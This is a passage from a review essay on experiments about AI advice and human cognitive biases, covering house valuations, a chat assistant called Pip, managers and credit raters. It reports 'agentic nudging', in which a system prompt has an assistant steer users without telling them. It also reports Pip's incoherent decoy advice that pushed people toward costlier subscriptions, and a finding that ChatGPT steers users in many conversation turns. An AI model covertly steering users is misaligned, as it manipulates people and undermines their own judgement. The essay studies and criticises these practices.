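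Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same question more carefully in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, with 421 people in the United States. Each participant valued 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then again after seeing an AI prediction. Participants earned a larger bonus the closer their valuations were to the actual sale prices.

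Participants saw six features of each house, but Guo and colleagues disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that they meant nothing to a reader. One AI model used all six features, so its predictions contained information that its users could not have worked out for themselves. The other used only the four features that people could understand. Guo and colleagues added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent.

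Guo and colleagues define the value of that information as follows:

complementary value = best payoff attainable from the person's estimate and the AI's prediction together − best payoff attainable from the person's estimate alone

The best payoff is what an ideal decision-maker would earn by using the information perfectly. Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Guo and colleagues' version instead divides the complementary value among the features, and highlights those through which the AI adds most to what people already know. They used an earlier group's unaided valuations of the houses to estimate what people already know.

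Some participants saw only the prediction, some saw it with ordinary attributions, and some saw ordinary attributions with the highlighting. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell between the first and second estimates.

| | Prediction only | Ordinary attributions | Attributions with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Model using the four clear features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

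Ordinary attributions added nothing in either row, even though they gave amounts in dollars, such as −$7,500 because a house was built in 1900 and −$13,300 because it had no fireplace. Haag and colleagues had suggested that euro amounts might make their plots more useful, and this result makes that less likely.

Highlighting helped when the model had more knowledge than its users, and the gain over both alternatives was statistically significant. With the other model, people who saw the highlighting improved by about a percentage point less than people who saw only the prediction. Guo and colleagues emphasize the gain, and they designed the experiment so that the first model would have something to add. But a firm using this kind of explanation would need to know beforehand whether its model had more knowledge than its users.

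Guo and colleagues also measured how far people's final estimates were from the AI's prediction, as a share of the sale price. For the first model, the average distance was 0.211 with ordinary attributions and 0.226 with the prediction alone. For the second, the averages were 0.203 and 0.259. So the ordinary attributions drew people closer to the AI's prediction without making them more accurate, as an anchor would, but the differences are small and were not tested. Participants who saw the highlighting with the first model ended furthest from the prediction on average, at 0.303, but three-quarters of their estimates were closer than 0.253, so a few extreme answers account for much of that average.

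Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared attributions with counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to change. A point counterfactual gives one such case, for instance a house with 20 square metres more floor space, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. Each of the 236 participants estimated house prices while seeing an AI's prediction, with either one of these types of explanation or none.

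Only the interval version reduced the error significantly compared with no explanation. Attributions (p = 0.163) and point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) also reduced it, but not significantly. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their description of the interval version as clearly superior is stronger than the evidence supports.

Two later rounds help to explain the gain. In one, people priced houses without the AI, and no group did better than any other. In the other, people chose for each house whether to price it themselves or let the AI do it. Those who had seen interval explanations chose the AI more often, but only when they had full information about the house. Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so a group that deferred more would also have looked more accurate. The interval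 explanations may have improved results mainly by leading people to follow the AI more often.

### Explanations that change what people believe

Participants in Röber and colleagues' experiment seemed to learn little from the explanations. However, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people can learn quite a lot from explanations, and that this can make their decisions worse.

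In their first study, 607 people played an investment game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger, who would either repay, doubling the player's money, or keep everything. The player saw 10 traits of the borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. Everyone made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the original 10 again without help. Half the players also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction.

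| Share of decisions that maximised the player's payoff | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction with explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The players who saw explanations did worse, even after the AI was removed, largely because of how they judged competitiveness. They already distrusted very competitive borrowers, and the explanations, which showed that competitiveness did count against repayment, seem to have strengthened that distrust too much. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 per cent for players who saw only the prediction. They focused on one trait and overlooked that the prediction already took it into account.

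The explanations did not remove a mistaken belief. Players began by giving the most weight to agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's prediction. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen, but went back to their original weighting afterwards.

The second study tested this pattern on 153 people who worked in the German property industry. They estimated the asking price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed only in city, balcony and the local share of Green voters. Before and after using the AI, they used sliders to show how much they thought each feature added to the price. Bauer and colleagues described the change in these beliefs with a simple formula:

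new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

The second weight, 1 − *a*, is like the weight of advice, but it applies to the value of a balcony rather than the price of a flat. People who had no help or saw only predictions moved their beliefs by about 165 euros on average. People who saw explanations moved theirs by 299 euros, toward the explanations.

The experts adjusted their beliefs about 50 per cent more when an explanation agreed with them about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When they were confident in a belief, they gave the explanation a weight of about 0.45 if it agreed and 0.15 if it did not. When they were unsure, agreement made no significant difference. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone who updated rationally would not treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently. The experts' behaviour may be defensible, since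 a professional who is sure of something has some reason to doubt a system that contradicts it. The players' behaviour in the first study is harder to excuse, because those who took comfort from the explanations lost money as a result.

At the end, the experts priced a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and those who had seen the explanations applied their new beliefs there too. The explanations had shown that having many Green voters in a district added about 650 euros per square metre in Frankfurt and Cologne, and that having few took off about 610. In a Chemnitz district with few Green voters, these experts priced the flat at 3,140 euros, against 4,752 from the unaided group. In a district with many, they priced it at 6,092, against 5,231. Their estimates were no more accurate than anyone else's, so adjustments that were informative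 in Frankfurt and Cologne acted almost like ordinary anchors in Chemnitz.

### Dropping a correct judgement

If explanations make people more confident in the system, they might also lead people to abandon correct answers. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by asking 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then decided. About half also saw feature attributions. The original model was right 98 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right for only half of the cars in the experiment. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

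On average, people dropped 1.0 correct judgements to follow the AI and corrected 0.6 wrong ones, so the advice did more harm than good. This is unsurprising, since the AI was no more accurate than a coin flip. The important question here is whether explanations made things worse.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations indirectly led people to drop more correct judgements. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with dropping more correct judgements. Higher transparency ratings were also directly linked to dropping fewer correct judgements, but the indirect links outweighed the direct one.

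This chain is weaker than it looks. The study randomized only who saw an explanation. The other links come from a questionnaire that participants filled in after the task, and someone who had just followed the AI several times might well describe it as clear and competent for that reason. The correlation between seeing an explanation and dropping correct judgements was only 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for significance with 200 people. Explanations raised the transparency rating by 0.192 standard units, and each unit of transparency went with 0.173 more dropped judgements on the same scale, which implies an even smaller effect of about 0.03 (0.192 × 0.173).

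Explanations also did almost nothing to help people correct their own mistakes, with a correlation of 0.039. The adviser was wrong about half the cars, so people had many chances to use an explanation to catch an error, but there is no sign in these results that they did.

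## Experiments with chat assistants: giving answers or prompting reflection

Participants in the car and house experiments saw a valuation, a coloured light or a list of features, and they could not ask the system anything. A chat assistant based on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, can answer follow-up questions. It can also act as a reflective assistant, asking questions that prompt people to think, which should work better if the selective accessibility account of anchoring is right. In the experiments so far, however, people have mostly done better when the assistant gave them the answer.

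### An assistant called Pip

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that specialises in behaviour change, compared the two approaches. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who worked through scenarios designed to produce anchoring, the sunk cost fallacy, outcome bias and the decoy effect. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups:

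- The control group had no assistant.
- The optional group could click a button to consult Pip, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but could also answer without it.
- The shown group had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The message box already contained the words "Can you help me with this question?"
- The reflective group also had to send a message, but its version of Pip had instructions to ask open questions and not to provide solutions. One suggested question was what a successful outcome would look like.

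Pip had the text of each scenario in advance. For the anchoring question, its instructions also allowed it to discuss how the first part might affect answers to the second. Ordinary users get less help, since someone who asks a chat assistant about a price is unlikely to mention that the seller's figure may be influencing them.

### Anchoring: people took the answer

Participants said whether the average number of babies born in the US each day was higher or lower than a given number, 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest. The question stated that the number was random. Participants then gave their own estimates. The correct answer is about 9,900.

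Some estimates were enormous, so BIT compared medians. Without an assistant, the median was about 24,000 higher after the high anchor than after the low one. With the shown assistant, the gap was about 2,000 in BIT's chart, but its regression table implies 839. The figures below come from the regression table because it also gives approximate medians for each group.

| | Median after 100 | Median after 50,000 | Gap | Anchoring index |
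|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 589 | 24,192 | 23,603 | 0.47 |
| Optional | 589 | 10,173 | 9,584 | 0.19 |
| Shown | 8,829 | 9,668 | 839 | 0.02 |
| Reflective | 298 | 19,938 | 19,640 | 0.39 |

Using the chart's figure of 2,000 would raise the shown group's index to 0.04, still close to zero. A second table, which includes the fastest 5 per cent of participants, gives the control group's low-anchor median as 4,000 instead of 589. The 4,000 is probably a mistake, because adding so few people should not change a median that much and the other figures change far less.

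Both medians in the shown group were close to 9,900, which suggests that many people took Pip's answer. This was reasonable. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that people who follow advice they have good reason to think accurate are using information, not showing bias. But the result does not show that anyone became better at estimating. BIT did not ask for an estimate before the conversation, so nobody can calculate how much weight people gave the advice, and Pip never gave a deliberately wrong number that a careful person could have rejected.

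The optional assistant more than halved the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors, but only by lowering those made after the high anchor. The median after the low anchor stayed at 589, about a seventeenth of the true figure, probably because too few people who saw that anchor consulted Pip. The optional assistant looks like a large success on the anchoring index alone, although the assistant did nothing for the typical person who saw the low number.

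Reflection did not significantly reduce the gap, and it lowered the median after the low anchor from 589 to 298, further from the truth. BIT's essay *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) points out that the reflective group had no access to the correct figure. More specific questions might still have helped. For example, someone could divide the US population of about 340 million by a lifespan of about 80 years to estimate roughly 4.25 million births a year, or 11,600 a day. The general questions in Pip's instructions, such as what feels like the most important part of the problem, are less likely to prompt this calculation.

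### Sunk costs and lucky outcomes

In the sunk cost scenario, participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting. Half had paid a non-refundable 300 dollars or pounds. The others had paid a non-refundable deposit of 30 and owed 270 on the day. The local library then offered a free room with better facilities and easier parking. The hotel was the worse choice in both cases, because the money already paid was gone whichever room they used.

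In the outcome bias scenario, a taxi driver had two routes to the airport. A reliable app showed that drivers arrived late 15 per cent of the time on the express route and 11 per cent on the industrial route. The driver took the industrial route, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it. Participants then chose a route for the next trip. One missed flight is very little evidence against the app, so the industrial route remained the better choice.

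The table shows the approximate percentage of participants who chose the worse option, calculated from BIT's regression table. The regression table seems to have the labels for the two flight outcomes reversed, so the figures here follow BIT's written description.

| | No assistant | Optional | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hotel after paying 30 | 23 | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Chose the hotel after paying 300 | 52 | 47 | 32 | 53 |
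| Chose the express route after catching the flight | 33 | 32 | 20 | 41 |
| Chose the express route after missing the flight | 65 | 58 | 31 | 66 |

Showing people the assistant cut the sunk cost gap from 29 to 16 percentage points and the outcome bias gap from 32 to 10. Fewer people also chose the worse option in each of the four situations, which is better evidence of improved decisions than a smaller gap alone. As with the birth figures, though, Pip's advice was good. BIT reports that Pip told people the library was the better choice regardless of what they had spent.

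The reflective assistant also narrowed both gaps slightly, but not significantly. About as many people as in the control group chose the hotel after paying 300, while the share choosing it after paying 30 rose from 23 to 30 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Looking only at the gap would therefore make a worse decision look like a slight improvement.

### Advice that created a bias

The assistant did harm in the decoy scenario. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

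In the control group, adding the decoy did not increase the share of people who chose the combined subscription, so the usual decoy effect did not appear. The share choosing the cheap subscription still fell from about 78 to 68 per cent, which implies that people who moved away from it chose print only and got less than the combined subscription for the same price. In the shown group, the cheap subscription's share fell from about 85 to 55 per cent. Each customer who moves from the $59 subscription to a $125 one brings in another $66, so adding the decoy would earn the seller about $7 more per customer without the assistant and about $20 more with it.

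BIT looked at Pip's replies in user testing to find possible reasons. When there was no decoy, Pip sometimes described the expensive subscription as a "price anchor" meant to mislead, which made the cheap one look better. When there was a decoy, Pip correctly explained that the print-only option pushes people towards the combined subscription, but still recommended that subscription as the logical choice.

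The shown group improved most when the advice was sound and was swayed most when it was incoherent, as one would expect if people were largely following Pip. The incoherent advice is not a clean test of reliance, because no subscription is correct for everyone, but it is the only part of the experiment in which following Pip could easily mislead people.

### Reflection on a moral question

The reflective assistant did have a clear effect on one task. BIT asked whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a runaway train to another track or by shoving a man in front of it. About 27 per cent of people with the reflective assistant approved of shoving the man, compared with about 14 per cent of the control group. Approval of switching the train was similar in the two groups, at about 83 and 85 per cent.

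BIT suggests that the assistant led people to notice the similarity between the cases and judge them more consistently. Nearly all of the change came from more people approving of the shove. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. BIT notes that Kantian ethics gives a reason to treat the cases differently, because shoving the man uses him as a means. Questions can change people's judgements, but greater consistency is weak evidence that the new judgements are better.

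### Nothing carried over

After the main scenarios, BIT took Pip away and gave everyone two similar problems. One offered gym memberships, with a decoy for half of the participants. In the other, participants said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, and the scenario varied whether they had already bought a ticket.

The groups did not differ significantly on either problem. People who had avoided the sunk cost fallacy with Pip's help were no better at avoiding it minutes later. The decoy effect that Pip had produced did not carry over either, which is an advantage of advice with short-lived effects.

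The German property experts in Bauer and colleagues' experiment retained what they had learned from an AI's explanations, but they only had to remember particular amounts. Pip's users had to recognise a principle in an unfamiliar setting after seeing one example of it. Aczel and colleagues' students rarely managed this even after three hours of training, so Pip's result is not surprising. But it means that an assistant of this kind helps people only as long as they keep using it.

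### Who stayed to the end

The assistant slowed the experiment down, and many people gave up.

| | No assistant | Optional | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,301 | 1,285 | 1,301 | 1,221 |
| Finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Median time | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Included in the analysis | 1,163 | 1,018 | 862 | 750 |

BIT reports analysing 1,081 people in the optional group, but only 1,018 fits the total of 3,793. The analysis excludes the fastest 5 per cent of finishers in each group.

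People who finished were younger than those who left, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. The four groups still looked similar at the end on the characteristics BIT measured, but they may have differed in others, such as patience, which could protect people from bias.

BIT calculated Lee bounds, a worst-case estimate of how much uneven drop-out might have affected the results. The method assumes that everyone who finished with an assistant would also have finished without one. On that assumption, about 26 per cent of the control group's finishers would have dropped out if shown an assistant. Nobody knows which people these are, so the method removes that share of the control finishers first from one end of the range of answers and then from the other.

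In the hotel scenario, for example, 52 per cent of the control group chose the hotel after paying 300. If the extra 26 per cent had all chosen it, removing them would lower that share to about 35 per cent, close to the shown group's 32 per cent. Nearly all of Pip's apparent benefit would then have come from differences in who stayed in the experiment. BIT applied a more complicated version of this calculation to the gaps between groups and found that some results in every scenario could shrink substantially or reverse.

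The worst case is extreme, because it requires almost everyone who left to have leaned towards the same answer. Drop-out also poorly explains why two medians were so close to the true number of births. The evidence that Pip changed answers to the births question is therefore strong, but the evidence that it reduced the sunk cost gap by 13 points is weaker.

### Reflection with the answer still available

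A second experiment also found no advantage in a reflective prompt. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025), 434 people made decisions, talked to ChatGPT once and then decided again. ChatGPT had either a standard system prompt (instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation and that users normally do not see) or one meant to encourage reflection.

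The standard version significantly reduced the effect of bias in every scenario, and the reflective prompt did not produce a larger reduction. Because participants answered before and after using ChatGPT, Wyszynski and colleagues could see whether individuals changed their minds, which BIT could not. But every participant used ChatGPT, so some of the improvement might have come from answering twice. This does not affect the comparison between the two prompts.

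Asking people to think first can help if they can still get the answer afterwards. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens a losing door. The contestant should switch to the other closed door, although switching seems to make no difference.

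One group had no help. A second could click on three ready-made ChatGPT prompts while solving each puzzle. The replies were always accurate. The third group had a chance to answer alone first, then saw the puzzle again with the same prompts and gave a final answer.

| | People | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | 33% | none |
| Help available from the start | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
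| Own answer first, then help | 39 | 67% | 1.33 |

The third group scored only 38 per cent on its first attempt, so nearly all of its advantage appeared once help was available. Hussein Keke and colleagues explain this with a theory that people think harder when they notice a conflict between two answers. Committing to an answer first makes a conflict with ChatGPT's reply easier to notice.

A simpler explanation is that people who answered first used twice as many prompts, and every prompt led to a correct reply. Those who had help from the start averaged fewer than one prompt across two puzzles, so many of them can't have asked about both. As with BIT's optional assistant, many people did not benefit from good advice because they never looked at it. The experiment shows that a pause can make people more willing to consult an accurate assistant, but it can't show whether a pause helps them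 reject bad advice, because the replies were never wrong.

The same theory may explain why BIT's reflective assistant did so badly. Extra thought can lead people to question their first answer, but also to find reasons for it. The reflective version's instructions gave users no rival answer, so some of them may have spent the time justifying the hotel they had already booked, though BIT did not test this.

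Questions may be more useful after an assistant has given its answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier research in which people spotted flawed claims better when questions prompted them to reason about an assistant's answer. Spotting a flawed claim is a different problem from resisting a random anchor. People who already have a claim can use a question to look for its weak points, whereas BIT's reflective group had to come up with a number on its own.

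### Agentic nudging

Designers can also reduce bias through the system prompt, by instructing the assistant to steer people away from an error without telling them it is doing so. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, calls this agentic nudging. Its second study found that changes to the system prompt could shift well-established decision biases, and the paper describes the effects as remarkably large.

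A large effect still leaves open whether people decided better, and the same method could tell a chatbot to promote a worse product.

The first study in *Experimenting with GenAI* compared two ways of testing AI advice. Some participants saw the advice in screenshots, while others talked to a live assistant. The two groups behaved differently, and the screenshots could overstate the effect of the advice. People also used the live assistant in very different ways, and whether it helped depended on how they used it.

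This is a reason for caution about experiments with fixed advice, including the ready-made replies in Hussein Keke and colleagues' puzzles. A screenshot shows everyone the same words, while a real user may ask a vague question, argue, or stop reading. BIT's experiment was more realistic because it used a live model, but many conversations probably began the same way because the first message was already in the box.

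### Whose judgement is it?

Agentic nudging faces an objection that measuring effect sizes can't resolve. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) argues that hidden steering can leave people with decisions that are no longer their own, even when the designer means well. He accepts that people now face too many choices to manage without help, but worries that this help will come from systems that quietly set their priorities for them, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

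By his test, a judgement is a person's own if they would still hold it after stopping to consider the relevant questions. Suppose a hungry customer in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A delivery app displays a banner with the most popular dish in the area, and the customer orders that instead for fear of missing out. The app removed no options and displayed nothing false, but the customer would not defend that reason on reflection.

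By this test, some of Pip's influence seems acceptable. Someone who learned that 50,000 was a random number and that the true number of births is about 9,900 would be unlikely to want to return to their original estimate. The decoy advice does worse, because someone who considered whether they wanted a printed magazine at all might no longer agree that "the combined subscription is the logical choice."

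Koralus also raises objections that apply when such systems are widely used. A warning label on a soft drink is the same for everyone, so people can discuss it and complain about it. If an assistant nudges each user differently, nobody shares the experience, and it is much harder to hold the designer to account. He expects a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges" to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

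He also worries about learning, because a nudge depends on its designer's view of how the world works, and people who always rely on it get less practice at noticing when that view is out of date. BIT's finding that nothing carried over is consistent with this worry, although a few minutes with Pip can't show the effects of years of use.

The usual reply is that influence is unavoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading advocate of nudges, argues that every choice comes with some default or framing, so objecting to nudging in general is pointless. BIT takes the same view of language models. It writes that "there really is no neutral design" and concludes that there is a case for making their influence beneficial.

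There is evidence that assistants influence people even without being instructed to. According to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, people were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of its reviews. The researchers tested mostly small or older models, so the figure may differ for current ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that ChatGPT steered the user in 18.3 per cent of turns and tried but failed to do so in another 24.6 per cent. It also warns that an update to the model can change this steering without users noticing.

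Koralus does not think this settles the matter. He argues that framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, and that some shrink as people gain experience. He also distinguishes frames that nobody designed from frames built for a purpose. An old city can have a layout that no planner drew, and calling the Amazon rainforest garden architecture would not prove that garden architecture is inevitable.

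The reply that some influence is unavoidable works against anyone who wants an assistant with no influence at all. It is a much weaker defence of hidden steering, because a designer can still choose whether to tell users about the influence. BIT asks who would set the goals and how users could detect the influence, and it recommends that assistants be open when they try to move someone away from a bias.

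As an alternative, Koralus proposes an assistant that acts like a good philosophy tutor and helps people reach views they can defend. The reflective version of BIT's assistant, Pip, seems similar, but it was instructed to hold answers back, while a tutor also makes sure the student knows the main views on a subject. The reflective version's failure on the births question is therefore evidence against withholding information more than against Koralus's proposal. A fairer test would let the assistant supply facts and ask questions about them.

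Researchers can also test whether steering depends on secrecy by showing people the system prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this with chatbots that argued for a policy position. Some participants saw only a label saying they were talking to an AI. Others learned which position the chatbot would promote and that it had instructions not to mention this, which they could read word for word. Disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive.

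Political persuasion differs from debiasing, and people may be more willing to accept help with a sunk cost than an attempt to change their politics. The experiment could be repeated with an agentic nudge. If people still avoided the bias after reading the prompt, the objection that the nudge bypasses their judgement would be much weaker.

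## Experiments with managers and professional judges

Most participants in the price and chat experiments were members of the public with no particular expertise. Managers make decisions for a living, and many already rely on AI to make them. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of the managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of other employees. The older software that property valuers and marketing managers tried mostly did calculations, whereas a chat assistant can write the whole plan, so the amount of thinking a manager hands over varies much more.

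### How much should a manager use it?

In *Generative AI and cognitive biases in strategic decision-making*, Cristofaro, Giardino and Augier (2026) gave 273 business professionals a market-entry problem to solve with little time and a lot of uncertainty. Anchoring, confirmation bias and overconfidence were weakest among people who made moderate use of generative AI, and stronger among those who used it very little or very heavily. The benefit weakened when people accepted the AI's suggestions with little scrutiny instead of questioning and comparing them.

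This finding is safest read as a correlation, because Cristofaro and colleagues don't specify in their abstract whether they assigned people to light, moderate or heavy AI use or let them choose. They call the experiment randomised but describe moderate use as "associated with" lower bias. If they assigned the amount of use at random, it probably caused the difference in bias, which would support advising managers to use AI in moderation. If people chose for themselves, the same curve could appear even if the AI had no effect on bias. For example, managers who had already made up their minds might ask one question and managers who were lost might ask twenty, which would leave the careful thinkers in the middle.

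Cristofaro, Giardino and Augier (2025), in *AI in strategic decision-making*, had reported the same pattern among 251 business development professionals, also on a market-entry problem. The sample and task are similar enough that this may be an earlier version of the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

A related experiment did assign the amount of AI use. In *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026) asked 252 professionals to propose extensions to a new vacuum cleaner. Three of the four groups first had to imagine the company's next ten years. Two of those three could use ChatGPT to do so, with a quota of exchanges. Three experts scored the proposals for business potential, distinctiveness and feasibility on a combined scale from 3 to 9.

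| Group (63 people each) | Average score |
|---|---|
| No foresight exercise, no ChatGPT | 5.10 |
| Foresight exercise, no ChatGPT | 6.25 |
| Foresight exercise, 5 to 15 exchanges | 7.20 |
| Foresight exercise, 16 or more exchanges | 5.35 |

The gaps are large, and because people were randomly assigned, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain them. But the quota was artificial. Someone who was finished after eight exchanges had to find eight more questions, and people in the high-use group spent less time on the task (45 minutes on average) than people in the moderate group (61 minutes). The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing people to keep chatting makes their ideas worse, but much weaker evidence that a manager who naturally asks twenty questions would do better to stop at fifteen. The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at a plot from an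 18-person pilot and picking the point where scores changed. They also measured only the quality of ideas, not bias.

How managers use AI may matter more than how many exchanges they have with it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, describes a theoretical model in which managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually lose the judgement they gained from experience. Managers who have to explain and defend their decisions may gain judgement from using it. The model has not yet been tested in an experiment, but it fits the finding that scrutiny of the AI's suggestions mattered.

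Researchers can also avoid the problem of self-chosen use by comparing everyone who had access to AI with everyone who did not. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes an experiment that did this with business owners, who could ask an AI assistant anything about their business, as often as they liked. On average, access made almost no difference to sales and profits, but it raised revenues and profits by 15 per cent among owners whose businesses had been in the top half before the experiment, and performance fell by nearly 10 per cent in the bottom half. Because the researchers grouped owners by their earlier results, how much the owners chose to use the assistant could not affect the grouping.

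### A team of AI agents for strategy

Building good reasoning into software might help managers think better. *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment on this idea in which 976 managers in the US and UK planned a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Everyone watched a three-minute video on how to reason about a strategy as a chain of causes, then wrote a plan alone. They also gave the plan's chance of success and their confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 7.

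The managers then revised their plans. Some worked alone again, while others could chat with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The rest used Aristotle, a system built from three GPT-4o assistants. One assistant read each message and passed it either to a second, which proposed causal theories, or to a third, which explained and coached. The researchers labelled both chat windows "Aristotle" so that the name could not affect the results.

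Two experts rated all 1,952 drafts without knowing which condition each plan came from. The table shows how much more each measure rose from draft to draft with AI than without it.

| Extra change compared with no AI | GPT-4o | Three-assistant system |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| Manager's own confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
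| Experts' estimate of success (percentage points) | +6.2 | −0.9 |

The managers were optimistic before they had any help, putting the chance of success at 63 per cent on average, and even those who revised alone raised their estimate by about 5 points. The researchers conclude that AI amplifies overconfidence. This fits the three-assistant system, whose users became more confident in plans that the experts thought no better, but it fits GPT-4o poorly, because its users' plans improved and the experts raised their estimates of success by more than the managers did.

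The researchers also report in the abstract that experienced managers improved their plans with the three-assistant system "without confidence inflation", but their results contradict this. Among the 184 people with at least ten years of managerial experience, quality rose by 0.42 and confidence by 0.39, a larger rise in confidence than in the whole sample. These managers' self-reported tendency to defer to AI did not rise significantly. The quality gain was barely significant (p = 0.046), and it was found in one subgroup among many comparisons. GPT-4o raised the same group's quality by 0.20 with a standard error of 0.22, so the data can't show that the three-assistant system helped experienced managers more than GPT-4o did.

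People with doctorates used the three-assistant system differently. Of these users, 64 per cent sent it only one message, compared with 34 per cent of people with doctorates who had GPT-4o. Many of them seem to have handed over the task and accepted what came back. Their estimates of the plan's success rose by 8.4 points more than those of people without AI, with no significant gain in quality. However, their confidence in their reasoning, measured on a scale of 1 to 7, did not increase.

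The experiment measured "automation bias" with a questionnaire about attitudes to AI. Scores rose in both AI groups, and rose more with GPT-4o, the system that improved the plans. Since nobody planted a mistake in the AI's replies, the scores can't show whether managers would have accepted one. The ratings of plan quality are also weak evidence. Two other language models rated the plans and hardly agreed on exact scores (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although their averaged scores showed the same pattern as the experts', with a gain for GPT-4o and none for the three-assistant system.

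### Credit ratings

Corporate credit rating is closer to the tasks for which firms already buy prediction software. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in South Korea in which 257 people each rated 30 anonymous companies. The raters were MBA students and final-year undergraduates rather than professionals.

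Each person estimated a company's rating on a 20-grade scale from 18 facts about it, such as total assets and annual sales. They then saw a machine learning model's rating and said whether they wanted to accept the advice and change their estimate. Only those who said yes could change it. They did this for ten companies in each of three sessions, spread over about two months. In the second experiment, people also saw the company's rating from the previous year before making their first estimate.

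The anchor that interested Lee and colleagues most was the person's own first rating. They measured how far people moved away from it like this:

relative dependence = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

When the final rating lies between the first rating and the advice, this equals the weight of advice.

People accepted the advice in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions, or about a third. They were more likely to accept it when it was far from their own rating, by about 7 percentage points for each extra grade of distance in the first experiment and 5 in the second. But when they accepted distant advice, they moved a slightly smaller share of the way towards it. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that AI does not fully remove the pull of the first rating. It could also be ordinary caution, since a large gap between two ratings makes it more likely that one of them is wrong, and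 the rater can't tell which.

Participants who moved closer to the AI's advice were more accurate. Adopting the AI's rating in full, rather than keeping the first rating, was associated with a final rating about 3.2 grades closer to the correct one in the first experiment and 2.2 grades closer in the second. In a joint analysis of both experiments, the gains were 1.1 and 1.8 grades, so their size depends considerably on the statistical model. Some gain was to be expected, because the AI was more accurate than the people using it.

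One result does suggest that people learned. In the first experiment, the ratings they gave before seeing any advice on a company moved closer to the AI's by about 0.04 of a grade with each company they rated. When last year's rating was on the screen, these initial ratings moved away from the AI's within a session. A previous rating seems to give people another reference point. But the same analysis includes large differences between sessions, so the gap may still have narrowed over the two months.

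The experiments can't settle the question in the paper's title. Everyone received AI advice, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Nobody saw a deliberately high or low number, so there is no anchoring index. Lee and colleagues also overstate the model's precision. They write that a recommendation of 15 puts the true rating between 12.5 and 17.5 with 99 per cent probability, but the model's typical error was about 2.5 grades. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range covers about two-thirds of cases, and a 99 per cent range would extend about 6.5 grades either way.

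### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

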